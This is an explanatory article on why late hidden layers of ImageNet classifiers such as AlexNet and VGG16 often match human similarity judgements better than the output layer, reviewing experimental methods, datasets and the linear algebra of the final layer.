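# Why late hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers often match human judgements better than the output layer

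## How a classifier's layers are compared with human judgements

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Researchers usually build classifiers as neural networks and train them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images. A neural network processes a photograph in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Each layer therefore produces its own internal description of the photograph, and the last layer's description is a score for every category.

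Psychologists and computer scientists have compared these descriptions with people's judgements of which pictures are alike. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) tested a network called AlexNet layer by layer. Agreement with people rose with depth, peaked at the last layer before the categories, and then fell. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that in many networks trained with the simplest method, the category scores agreed with people better than the layer before them did. However, the two groups gave people different tasks and tested different outputs. Peterson and colleagues used the network's final probabilities and labels, while Muttenthaler and colleagues used the scores from which a network computes those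 probabilities. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences like these, so the definitions come first.

### One photograph through VGG16

Simonyan and Zisserman entered the VGG16 network in the 2014 ImageNet competition and described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Psychologists still use it widely, and its layers form a simple sequence. The "16" is the number of layers with trainable weights.

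VGG16 receives a photograph of a husky as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The image first passes through thirteen convolutional layers. Each layer slides small filters, three positions wide and three high, over its input and records how strongly the patch at every position matches each filter. Later layers apply their filters to the results of earlier ones, so they respond to larger parts of the image; three such layers in a row respond to a patch seven pixels across. Five times along the way, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of the grid. The result is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 values at each.

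Two fully connected layers follow, with 4,096 units each. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. A unit's value for a given picture is its activation, and the list of all activations in a layer is the picture's feature vector at that layer. The network replaces negative values with zero after every hidden layer (every layer between the input and the class scores), so hidden-layer features are never negative. The second fully connected layer is called the penultimate layer, or last hidden layer.

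A third fully connected layer turns the 4,096 penultimate features into 1,000 logits, the raw scores for the 1,000 classes. If *h* is the penultimate feature vector, the logits are

*z* = *Wh* + *b*,

where *W* is a table of weights with one row of 4,096 numbers per class and *b* adds a constant to each class. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*₁₀₀₀)).

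The softmax probabilities are positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between logits. Because softmax uses an exponential, a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times its probability. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, such as "Siberian husky".

| Stage in VGG16 | Numbers per photograph |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 150,528 |
| First convolutional layer | 3,211,264 |
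| Last convolutional layer, after pooling | 25,088 |
| First fully connected layer | 4,096 |
| Second fully connected layer (penultimate) | 4,096 |
| Logits | 1,000 |
| Softmax probabilities | 1,000 |
| Predicted label | 1 |

Authors use "output layer" for any of the bottom three rows, and "last layer" is even more ambiguous. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017), Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues write that the last layer of VGG16 explains human judgements best. They mean layer 16, which has one unit per class, so a reader who takes "last layer" to mean the last hidden layer gets their result backwards.

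### Similarity as evidence about the mind

A psychological representation is a person's mental description of an object. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from behaviour. Similarity judgements are especially useful because, as Peterson and colleagues argue, any complete set of similarities between objects implies some representation of those objects. A person who finds a husky and a wolf alike, and a truck unlike either, must be using a description in which the husky and the wolf lie close together. With enough judgements, researchers can reconstruct the layout of the whole set.

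Instead of collecting similarity judgements, researchers can ask people to list an object's properties. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* why this works less well. People asked about a tomato without any context are unlikely to mention that it can be thrown, although that property matters when an audience dislikes a speaker. In similarity judgements, participants choose and weight the properties themselves, consciously or not, so the researcher has to work out afterwards which properties they used.

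These comparisons also assume that mental similarity behaves like distance in a space. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) list the standard objections in *Inverse MDS*. A cat and a dog can look more alike when a bird is added to the group. People may judge Korea more similar to China than China to Korea, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. Defenders of the spatial view reply that the weights of the dimensions shift with the context and the task. That reply probably answers the objections, but it means that a classifier's feature vectors, which are fixed for each photograph and layer, have to match human similarities that depend partly on how people were asked for them.

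Three ways of asking supply most of the data.

In the first method, people rate how similar two pictures are. Peterson and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rate pairs of photographs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). They used six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. Each set contains 7,140 pairs, and every pair got ten ratings, for a total of 428,400 ratings from over 1,200 people. The method is simple and treats each pair separately. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, and a participant's sense of what counts as a 6 may drift over a long session.

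The second task shows three pictures and asks which is the odd one out, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. People don't rate similarity on a scale, so their answers can't differ merely because some people give higher ratings than others. The third picture provides context for the choice. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people pair tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but if wine replaces the table, they may pair milk with wine, since both are drinks. The share of trials in which people pair two objects, averaged over many different third pictures, measures how similar the objects are in general.

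In the third task, participants drag small images around an on-screen arena, putting similar ones close together. Each move sets an image's distance to all the others in view. A flat screen can show only two dimensions, so in the version that Kriegeskorte and Mur designed, participants go on to arrange subsets of the images. The program picks out images that were placed close together, the participant spreads them over the whole arena, and the program combines all the arrangements into one table of distances. Jozwik and colleagues used such data from 16 people, who each spent an hour arranging 92 images of objects cut out from their backgrounds. Nobody told them which properties to use, and afterwards all but one said they had arranged the images by category.

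These tasks measure different aspects of similarity. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) ran eight similarity tasks with 100 online participants each. For photographs of natural objects, sorting tasks mainly reflected what the objects are, response-time tasks mainly reflected how they look, and choice tasks such as the odd-one-out task reflected both.

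### The THINGS triplets

The largest collection of odd-one-out answers belongs to THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts and 26,107 photographs, with at least 12 photographs per concept. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) sampled the concepts systematically from American English nouns for concrete things that people can picture and name. The set is much broader than the animals and furniture used in earlier experiments. It also differs from ImageNet's categories, where 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

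The similarity data came in two main releases. The first had 1.46 million responses from 5,301 online workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which has 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people. Participants saw photographs of three objects side by side, with one photograph representing each concept, and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions told them to focus on the object but did not specify what makes one odd. The median answer took under three seconds, so the data reflect quick impressions. The larger release covers less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of 1,854 objects, but each pair of objects appears in about eight trials on average.

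Random guessing would match the human answer a third of the time. The upper limit is well short of 100%, because people disagree. Some triplets have an obvious answer (cat, dog, candelabra) and others do not (knife, table, candelabra). To find the limit for the first release, researchers showed 1,000 randomly chosen triplets to 25 people each. If 15 people choose the table, 6 the knife and 4 the candelabra, the best strategy is to always answer "table", which matches 60% of them. The average of this largest share over all 1,000 triplets is the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. For the first release it was 67.22%, give or take about one point.

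So the usable scale runs from 33.3% to about 67%, and a layer that matches people on 50% of triplets is about halfway up that scale. In practice the top is slightly lower. Several groups have fitted a list of numbers for each object directly to the human answers, without any image classifier, and these models reach only around 64%. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (May 2026) reports 63.97% for a new method of this type and 64.12% for the established one.

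Published values for the ceiling run from 66.67% to 68.91%, depending on the paper and the set of repeated triplets. This range hardly affects a comparison between two layers tested on the same answers, but it does affect any claim that a model has "nearly reached" human agreement. The ceiling also applies to predicting people in general rather than a particular person. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person the same triplet twice, the answers agreed far more often, giving a ceiling of 86.34%. The repeats came only 16 to 20 trials apart, so memory may have helped, but a good part of the apparent noise in the pooled data is probably stable differences between individuals.

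### From activations to a score

The remaining step is to get an answer to the same question out of a layer. Imagine a penultimate layer with three units instead of 4,096, and three photographs with these features:

- wolf: (4, 2, 0)
- husky: (4, 0, 0)
- truck: (0, 0, 4)

The simplest measure of similarity is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors unit by unit and adds up the results. Wolf and husky get 4×4 + 2×0 + 0×0 = 16, and the truck gets 0 with either animal. Peterson and colleagues used this measure. It depends on both the pattern of activation and its strength, so doubling all the husky's features also doubles its similarity to the wolf. The cosine removes the effect of strength by dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. The wolf's vector has length √20, or about 4.47, and the husky's has length 4, so their cosine is 16/17.9 = 0.89. The other two cosines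 are 0. For vectors without negative entries, the cosine lies between 0 (no active unit in common) and 1 (the same pattern). In the tests of Muttenthaler and colleagues, it nearly always matched human judgements at least as well as the inner product did.

The most similar pair is wolf and husky, which leaves the truck as the odd one out. If the human participant also chose the truck, the triplet counts as a hit. The layer's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of all triplets that are hits. The margin doesn't affect the score, so cosines of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 would also have produced a hit. This result applies only to the penultimate layer, because the next layer has to give wolves and huskies different class scores, which can change the similarities.

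Ratings and screen arrangements need another method, because they give a degree of similarity for every pair. The usual one is representational similarity analysis (RSA). *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provides software and a step-by-step account. Researchers compute the similarity of every pair of pictures from the layer's features and put the values in a table with a row and a column for each picture. Many use dissimilarities instead, which changes nothing essential. The human judgements give a second table of the same shape, and the score is the correlation between the two, with each pair counted once. The 92 images of Jozwik and colleagues make 4,186 pairs, and the toy example would make three. Because the size of the table depends only on the number of pictures, RSA can compare 4,096 features, 1,000 logits and the judgements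 of a group of people sorting pictures.

Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks rather than values. A step from 0.2 to 0.4 in cosine need not match an equal step in human judgement, and a rank correlation compares only the order of the pairs. Their noise ceiling for RSA is a band. The upper edge is the average correlation of single participants with the group's mean table, which is slightly too high because each participant contributed to that mean. The lower edge is the average correlation of each participant with the mean of all the others. A layer whose score falls inside the band explains about as much as the data allow.

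Research groups have made different choices at almost every step. Peterson and colleagues report the share of variance in the ratings that the inner products explain. Jozwik and colleagues start from squared distances and use one kind of rank correlation, while Muttenthaler and colleagues start from correlations between feature vectors and use another. Scores from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly, and the order of the layers within one paper is safer evidence.

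Each of these measures can be applied to a layer's raw or reweighted activations. A raw comparison, also called zero-shot, uses the activations as the network produces them, without fitting them to human data. A reweighted comparison first fits a linear transformation of the activations to some of the human judgements, so that some features count more than others, and then tests the transformed activations on judgements not used in the fitting.

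### What depends on the choice of layer

Psychologists want these features for their models of how people learn categories, which need a description of each object as input. For decades, researchers got this description by using artificial objects, such as coloured shapes, whose properties they had set themselves. Photographs come with no such description. Researchers can derive one from similarity judgements, but only for pictures that people have judged, whereas a classifier can produce a feature vector for any photograph. Peterson and colleagues reweighted such vectors and used them to predict how hard people would find it to learn new categories of natural images. If the features come from an unsuitable layer, a sound theory of learning may predict people's behaviour poorly because of its input.

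The other use of these comparisons is to test the network. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the odd-one-out task from the THINGS experiment to VGG16. They computed 20 million choices from its penultimate features for 24,102 photographs, then extracted the main dimensions behind those choices and behind the human ones. The human dimensions mostly concerned what objects are, while many more of the network's concerned how objects look or mixed the two. Differences like this may limit how well models perform in practice. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, retrained several vision models to judge similarity more as humans do, the models also became better at classifying new kinds of images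 from a single example per class in 32 of 40 comparisons.

Any measure of how well a classifier matches human judgements applies to a particular layer. Mahner and colleagues chose the penultimate layer because it is closest to the network's behaviour and because it matched people best in their own checks. They found that the visual bias was even stronger in the convolutional layers. In their 2022 comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues computed raw odd-one-out accuracy for the penultimate layer and the logits of each standard ImageNet classifier, and reported the higher of the two.

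## How agreement with people changes from the first layer to the last

AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has eight layers with trainable weights. Layers 1 to 5 are convolutional, layers 6 and 7 are fully connected with 4,096 units each, and layer 8 computes the 1,000 class scores. With so few layers, researchers can easily test each one against people's similarity judgements, and two groups published such comparisons in 2017. Both found that late layers match people better than early ones, but one found the best match in layer 7, the penultimate layer, and the other in layer 8.

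### Two depth profiles of AlexNet

In an earlier, smaller experiment, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, collected ratings for 120 photographs of animals and compared them with CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. They tested its last three convolutional layers and its two hidden fully connected layers. For each layer, they fitted one weight per feature to the ratings. Agreement rose with depth, and the fully connected layers did much better than the convolutional ones. The experiment did not test the output layer, so it could not show whether agreement keeps rising up to that layer.

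In the same paper, HOG and SIFT, two older sets of simple, hand-designed features that describe edges and local patterns, explained less than 1% of the variance in the animal ratings. CaffeNet's penultimate layer explained 32% without any fitting.

The later study by Peterson and colleagues covered all six sets of photographs and every layer of AlexNet, again with one fitted weight per feature. In all six sets, the share of variance explained rose with depth, peaked at layer 7 and fell at the output. They tested the output both as softmax probabilities and as the predicted label, written as 1,000 numbers that are all zero except for a one at the chosen class. With these labels, two photographs count as similar only if the network puts them in the same class, so a correctly labelled leopard is as different from a cheetah as from a bee.

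Agreement with people probably doesn't fall at the classification layer mainly because that layer has fewer features, although Peterson and colleagues point out that it has to shrink 4,096 features to 1,000. GoogLeNet, another classifier, has only about 1,000 features in its last hidden layer. In Peterson and colleagues' 2016 experiment, these features explained 72% of the variance after reweighting, compared with 69% for CaffeNet's 4,096.

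Jozwik and colleagues tested every layer of AlexNet and VGG16 against the arrangements that 16 people made of 92 objects, and also fitted weights to the human data. Layer 8 of AlexNet and layer 16 of VGG16 each predicted the arrangements better than every earlier layer in the same network, and these differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No layer of either network reached the noise ceiling. VGG16 matched people no better than AlexNet did, although it is a much better classifier (its top guess is wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet pictures, against 42.6% for AlexNet).

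In a third AlexNet profile, agreement peaks at a different layer again. *Skeletal descriptions of shape provide unique perceptual information for object recognition* compared people's judgements of 30 objects, each shown from three angles, with raw distances in every convolutional and fully connected layer. Layer 6 matched best, with a correlation of 0.34. The peak may have come earlier because people in that experiment were judging shape.

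### Why agreement rises with depth

Jozwik and colleagues also tried to find out what the layers represent. They asked 15 people to describe the 92 images both by visible features, such as "eye", and by categories, such as "animal". Another 14 people checked which descriptions applied to which images. After merging descriptions that nearly always went together, the researchers had 120 visual features and 114 categories. Two objects either match or differ on each description, so the researchers could use each list to predict how similar any two objects are, without any image processing.

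The researchers then compared these predictions with each layer's. The convolutional layers correlated more strongly with the feature descriptions, and the fully connected layers with the categories. The change was gradual:

- Early convolutional layers mostly matched descriptions of colour and contour.
- Late convolutional layers matched descriptions of object parts best.
- Fully connected layers matched basic categories such as "face" and broad ones such as "organism". The match was strongest in the final layer of class scores.

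Participants arranged the images mostly by category, in four main clusters (humans, other animals, natural objects and manmade objects), with a tight group of faces inside the human cluster. Most people would put a lemon with other fruit, while a representation based on colour and outline would put it next to a yellow ball. So agreement probably rises with depth because later layers group objects more like the participants did. AlexNet's last layer showed all four clusters, but VGG16's showed only the clusters for humans and natural objects.

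Fitted weights improved agreement with human judgements in the late convolutional layers and most of the fully connected ones, but not in the early and middle layers. This counts against the possibility that early layers contain the right information but give it too little weight. The evidence is limited because Jozwik and colleagues fitted only one weight per filter in the convolutional layers, and a more flexible fit might have recovered more.

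The category descriptions predicted the human arrangements better than any layer of either network, and came very close to the noise ceiling. The exception was the list of narrow categories such as "great dane", which did not predict the arrangements at all. Adding AlexNet's layer 8 to the full category list did not improve the prediction. For these 92 objects, the category labels people had written down already contained everything in the late layers that helped predict the arrangements. The late layers seem to do well because they approximate broad human categories, but they fall short because sorting images into 1,000 narrow ImageNet classes is a poor way to learn those categories.

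If that is right, networks trained on broad categories should match people better. Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested this in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They trained AlexNet-style networks from scratch on the same ImageNet pictures and changed only the labels. To make eight broad classes, they computed each picture's features with a pretrained model called CLIP, found the three directions along which these features vary most, and split the pictures at the median along each direction (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

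The eight-class networks matched the THINGS similarity data better than networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and this advantage held for 82% of the 1,854 object concepts. They also scored higher than every pretrained model in the comparison, including much larger ones. The advantage over the 1,000-class network did not require CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote and so may have passed human categories on to the new labels. Mehta and Bonner also defined eight classes by hand, from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, indoor or outdoor. A network trained on those classes still matched people better than the 1,000-class network, though not quite as well as the one trained on CLIP's classes.

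This is fairly strong evidence that broad category structure drives the agreement, but it doesn't show which of the last two layers should match people best. Although the class scores are the most categorical layer in Jozwik and colleagues' data, their categories are ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes.

### Logits and penultimate features in many networks

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the logits with the penultimate layer in a wide range of networks, using three sets of human judgements. The main set was the THINGS odd-one-out data. The other two came from experiments in which people arranged images on a screen. Each experiment collected data from 20 people in 2019. Cichy and colleagues used 118 natural images, and King and colleagues used three images from each of 48 categories.

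Muttenthaler and colleagues tested each layer with and without reweighting its features. Their reweighting was more flexible than that of the AlexNet studies, which gave each feature a single weight. They multiplied the feature vector by a fitted square matrix, so each new feature could be a mixture of all the old ones. They fitted this matrix on THINGS triplets only. To make the test fair, they divided the objects rather than the triplets into training and test groups, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two. That left about 433,000 triplets for fitting and 54,000 for testing. They then applied the matrix unchanged to the two arrangement datasets.

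The outcome depended on whether they reweighted the layers:

| Comparison | Layer that matched people better |
|---|---|
| Raw, networks trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy | Logits, consistently |
| Raw, networks trained with other objectives | Often the penultimate layer |
| Reweighted | Penultimate layer, nearly always |

Softmax cross-entropy, the standard way to train a classifier, adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct class. AlexNet, VGG16 and most other well-known ImageNet networks belong in the first row. For these networks, the common claim that the last hidden layer matches people best is false in a raw comparison with the logits but usually true after reweighting.

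Reweighting also raised the scores by between a tenth and a seventh of the distance from guessing to the noise ceiling. In AlexNet, the better of the two raw layers matched people's choices on 50.47% of the THINGS triplets, and the reweighted penultimate layer matched them on 53.84%. The figures were 52.09% and 55.86% for VGG16, and 51.02% and 56.05% for one version of ResNet-50, a deeper network.

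Another experiment in the same paper helps to explain the reversal. The researchers tested 16 networks, all trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy, on 12 other image collections, including foods, cars, pets and textures. For each collection, they trained one simple classifier on the penultimate features and another on the logits. The penultimate features gave higher accuracy for nearly all networks and collections.

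The network computes the logits only from the penultimate features, so the last step can rearrange or lose information about the picture but cannot add any. The logits have an advantage in a raw comparison, which tests how the features are already arranged. Reweighting the features or training a new classifier on them tests what one can extract from them, which favors the penultimate layer because it has lost less information.

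### Why the AlexNet studies disagree

Both AlexNet profiles used reweighted features, so the difference between raw and reweighted comparisons can't explain why the profiles conflict. But the two studies differ in almost everything else.

| | Peterson and colleagues | Jozwik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output tested | Softmax probabilities and predicted labels | Class scores |
| Pictures | Six sets of 120 photographs, most sets with one kind of object | 92 objects of many kinds on plain grey |
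| Human task | Rating pairs from 0 to 10 | Arranging images on a screen |
| Participants | Over 1,200 | 16 |
| Similarity measure | Inner product | Squared distance |
| Fitted weights | Positive or negative | Never negative |
| Data held out for testing | Pairs of pictures | Whole pictures |
| Score | Share of variance explained | Rank correlation |

The first row probably matters most. The class scores in Jozwik and colleagues' paper are almost certainly logits. They don't say so outright, but they count the top layer, which they call "the last scores layer", among the fully connected layers with weights, and the softmax step has no weights.

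Logits and probabilities can give very different similarities. When a network is confident, softmax pushes nearly all of the 1,000 probabilities close to zero. For a photograph of a leopard, the logit for "cheetah" may still be much higher than the logit for "bee", but both probabilities can be too small to affect a similarity score. The fall at the end of Peterson and colleagues' profile may therefore come from the softmax step rather than from the class scores themselves. This possibility weakens their inference from the fall that the ratings depend on information that is high-level "yet non-semantic", because a fall caused by softmax would be little evidence of whether people used the meaning of the pictures.

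However, this explains only half of the conflict. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the reweighted penultimate layer nearly always matches people better than the reweighted logits. Jozwik and colleagues also compared these two layers after reweighting, but found that the logits matched people better in both of their networks. Something must have reduced their penultimate layers' agreement with people.

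Their own paper suggests that the cause may have been sparse features, meaning that few units responded to each picture. Layers 14 and 15 of VGG16, the two hidden fully connected layers, predicted the arrangements poorly, and they were the only fully connected layers that reweighting failed to improve. They predicted large differences for only a few image pairs. The researchers also report a preliminary observation that objects cut out from their backgrounds produce sparser features than ordinary photographs do. A weight fitted to a unit that responds to only a few of the training pictures is unlikely to help with new ones.

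The amount of data may have made this worse. In each round of fitting, Jozwik and colleagues used 84 of the 92 images, which make 3,486 pairs. The penultimate layer needs 4,096 weights, more than there are pairs, while the class scores need only 1,000. Their method penalises large weights, which makes such a fit possible but not necessarily accurate. When they added AlexNet's layers 6 and 7 to the category descriptions, the prediction got worse, and they suggest that the large number of fitted parameters may be why. Peterson and colleagues had more pairs for fitting, about 5,950 in each set.

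Peterson and colleagues also tested their hidden layers more leniently, by holding out pairs of pictures, so both pictures in a test pair had usually appeared in other pairs during fitting. When they held out whole pictures instead, the variance explained by VGG's penultimate layer fell from 67% to 35% for the furniture ratings and from 84% to 74% for the animal ratings. They report this stricter test only for VGG, so the lead of AlexNet's layer 7 might shrink under it.

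The most likely explanation is that each study put a different layer at a disadvantage. Peterson and colleagues tested the output in a form that discards most of the similarity between classes, and Jozwik and colleagues had too few pictures to fit the penultimate layer well. The range of objects may also have contributed, since categories matter more in broad sets. Adding AlexNet's logits to the analysis of the ratings that Peterson and colleagues already collected would test much of this with little extra work.

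### Profiles from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover many more networks and confirm the rise with depth, but they rarely test the output. In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) tested 26 networks on Peterson and colleagues' six sets of photographs. They were looking for evidence of a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987. Under this law, people's tendency to treat two things alike drops steeply over short psychological distances and then levels off. If distances in a layer behave like psychological distances, a plot of human similarity ratings against those distances should show the same curve.

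The researchers looked at every layer of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16. Curved lines fitted the ratings reliably better than straight ones only in the last four hidden layers. The researchers tested only the final hidden layer of the other networks. On average, distances in that layer explained 87.1% of the variance in distances reconstructed from the human ratings, while a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the photographs explained 8%.

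Averaging helped make that figure far higher than earlier ones. The raw penultimate layer of VGG explained between 19% (furniture) and 58% (animals) of the variance in Peterson and colleagues' ratings. In a longer paper from the same year, *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard’s Universal Law of Generalization*, Carstensen, Favila and Frankland tested 24 networks and got 86.8% after sorting the image pairs into 100 groups by distance and averaging within each group. This removes most of the scatter between individual pairs. The high figure therefore describes the overall trend, and is much weaker evidence of how well a layer predicts the similarity of two particular photographs.

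The longer paper also found that the final hidden layers underestimated the similarity of pairs that people judged very alike, such as two photographs of giraffes. This error appeared in all the networks and all six sets of pictures.

Carstensen and colleagues' results also limit the category explanation. In the shorter paper, they replaced each picture with its category name and measured distances between the words, using numerical descriptions of word meaning. These distances fitted the human ratings substantially less well than the networks' distances did. Category labels were nearly sufficient in Jozwik and colleagues' broad set of objects, but appearance seems to count for more in Peterson and colleagues' sets, where people mostly compared animals with animals or chairs with tables.

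Agreement can also peak well before the end of a network. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) measured how closely each layer of 11 image models matches the graded way people perceive colours. In nine of the models, agreement fell toward the output. The two exceptions were masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures rather than by naming objects. Colour is a special case, since an object classifier should label a car as a car whatever its colour.

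Researchers have settled on the hidden layers without much further testing of the logits. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) analysed the penultimate layers of 162 models, on the grounds that this layer is closest to the model's behaviour and combines conceptual and perceptual information. The argument is reasonable, but the logits are even closer to behaviour. Mehta and Bonner also excluded the logits from their analysis. Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2022 comparison therefore remains the main evidence on the last two layers.

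Mehta and Bonner improved on how earlier work chose a layer. They picked the best hidden layer of each network on 370 object concepts and reported its score on the other 1,484, which prevents a layer from looking good by luck on the test data. They also trained three copies of their 1,000-class network from different random starting weights. In one copy, the layer that best matched human similarity judgements came later than in the other two. Both 2017 studies tested a single trained copy of AlexNet, so some of their disagreement about neighbouring layers could be due to chance.

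## What the final layer does to the features

The network computes the logits from the penultimate layer's features *h* in one step, multiplying them by a matrix of class weights and adding a constant for each class: *z* = *Wh* + *b*. Any difference in how well the two layers match human judgements must therefore come from this step, which is simple enough to analyze exactly.

### The logits as reweighted features

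Leave the constants *b* aside at first. For two photographs *i* and *j*, the inner product of the logits is

*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ = (*Wh*ᵢ)ᵀ(*Wh*ⱼ) = *h*ᵢᵀ(*W*ᵀ*W*)*h*ⱼ,

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Without the term in the middle, this would be the inner product of the penultimate features. Comparing logits is therefore the same as comparing penultimate features under a fixed weighting, *W*ᵀ*W*. The network learned this weighting from class labels alone, so it favours whatever separates the 1,000 classes.

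The constants make little difference. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) show in *ViM*, a paper on detecting unfamiliar pictures, that measuring the features from a point where all the logits are zero removes the constants. The formula then holds for the shifted features.

The wolf, husky and truck from the earlier example had the penultimate features (4, 2, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4). Suppose the network has three classes with these weights:

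- wolf: (1, 2, −1)
- husky: (2, −2, −1)
- truck: (−1, 0, 2)

The wolf photograph's logit for "wolf" is 1×4 + 2×2 − 1×0 = 8, and its three logits are (8, 4, −4). The husky photograph's logits are (4, 8, −4) and the truck's are (−4, −4, 8). The wolf-husky cosine falls slightly, from 0.89 in the penultimate layer to 0.83. The truck's cosine with either animal falls from 0 to −0.83.

*W*ᵀ*W* shows where the drop comes from:

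| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 6 | −2 | −5 |
| Unit 2 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | −5 | 0 | 6 |

Each number on the diagonal weights the activity that two pictures share in one unit. The −5 lowers the similarity of two pictures when one activates unit 1 and the other activates unit 3. The animals activate unit 1 and the truck activates unit 3, so the final layer makes the truck less similar to the animals.

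A real network's table is too large to read this way. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) uses singular value decomposition, a standard tool, to find the directions in feature space that a linear classifier relies on. With the toy weights, this method shows that the final layer multiplies inner products by 11.6 along one direction, in which unit 1 rises while the other two fall. This is roughly the contrast between animals and trucks. Along the direction in which all three units rise together, the factor is only 0.7.

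This stretching may be why raw logits often match people better than raw penultimate features. *W*ᵀ*W* is a sum with one term per class, so a direction that many classes' weights share is counted many times. Hundreds of ImageNet's classes are animals, and if their weights share a direction, the final layer will amplify the contrast between animals and everything else, which people also care about. But this is only a plausible account, because the training objective also shapes the features.

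The formula gives a firmer explanation for the reversal after reweighting. Muttenthaler and colleagues also multiply the features by a matrix and take inner products, but they choose the matrix to predict human answers. If multiplying the logits by some matrix *A* makes their similarities match human judgements well, multiplying the penultimate features by *AW* gives exactly the same similarities. With enough human data, a flexible fit to the penultimate layer can therefore do at least as well as a fit to the logits.

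Using one weight per feature can change the numbers on the diagonal of the table but cannot produce the −5. Jozwik and colleagues fitted only weights of this kind, so their penultimate layers could not reproduce what the final layer does. That may be another reason why the logits performed better in their study.

### What the class weights ignore

The final layer can also discard information. Suppose the toy network had a fourth unit that responded to snow and had a weight of zero for all three classes. If a wolf and a truck were both photographed in snow, and each produced an activation of 4 in that unit, the cosine similarity of their penultimate-layer features would rise from 0 to 0.47, but their logits would not change.

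In real networks, the ignored directions are usually mixtures of units. A layer that turns *K* numbers into fewer numbers, *M*, must have such directions, normally *K* − *M* of them (*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, 2020). VGG16's final layer turns 4,096 features into 1,000 logits, so a picture's features can vary in 3,096 independent directions without affecting any class score.

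These directions contain information about pictures. Wang and colleagues tested ways of detecting pictures that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. One method uses only the angle between a picture's features and the directions that the class weights use. With a classifier called BiT, it distinguished photographs of textures from ImageNet photographs with a score of 95.5%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, and it beat the methods based on logits or probabilities. It did worse on nature photographs, which they attribute to the fine distinctions between classes that those pictures require. These results don't show that people use the information the class weights ignore when they judge similarity, but anyone who fits a transformation to the penultimate layer can use it.

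The logits still retain a good deal of information about the picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained networks to reconstruct photographs from each layer of AlexNet. Reconstructions from the 1,000 logits were blurry, but the colours and rough positions of objects were usually right. Even reconstructions from the class probabilities kept colours and rough contours. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) found that information about the picture generally declines from layer to layer, yet the logits of a network for handwritten digits reflected the style and slant of the writing. Newer models that answer questions about pictures seem to retain such details too. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) report in *What do your logits know?* that a model's highest logits reveal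 properties of an object that the question never mentioned, such as its material.

However, a layer can contain information that hardly affects the similarities computed from it. A reconstruction network can learn to recover colour from small differences between logits, but these differences have little effect on cosine similarity. This distinction matters even more for the softmax, which comes next.

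### From logits to probabilities and labels

For the wolf photograph, softmax turns the logits (8, 4, −4) into probabilities of about 98.2% for "wolf", 1.8% for "husky" and 0.0006% for "truck". The husky photograph gets the same numbers with the first two swapped. The cosines change as follows:

| Layer | Wolf and husky | Wolf and truck |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate features | 0.89 | 0 |
| Logits | 0.83 | −0.83 |
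| Softmax probabilities | 0.04 | 0.00001 |
| Predicted label | 0 | 0 |

The husky-truck cosine equals the wolf-truck cosine in every row. In the first three layers, the truck is the odd one out. With predicted labels, all three pairs have a similarity of 0, so there is no way to choose an odd one out.

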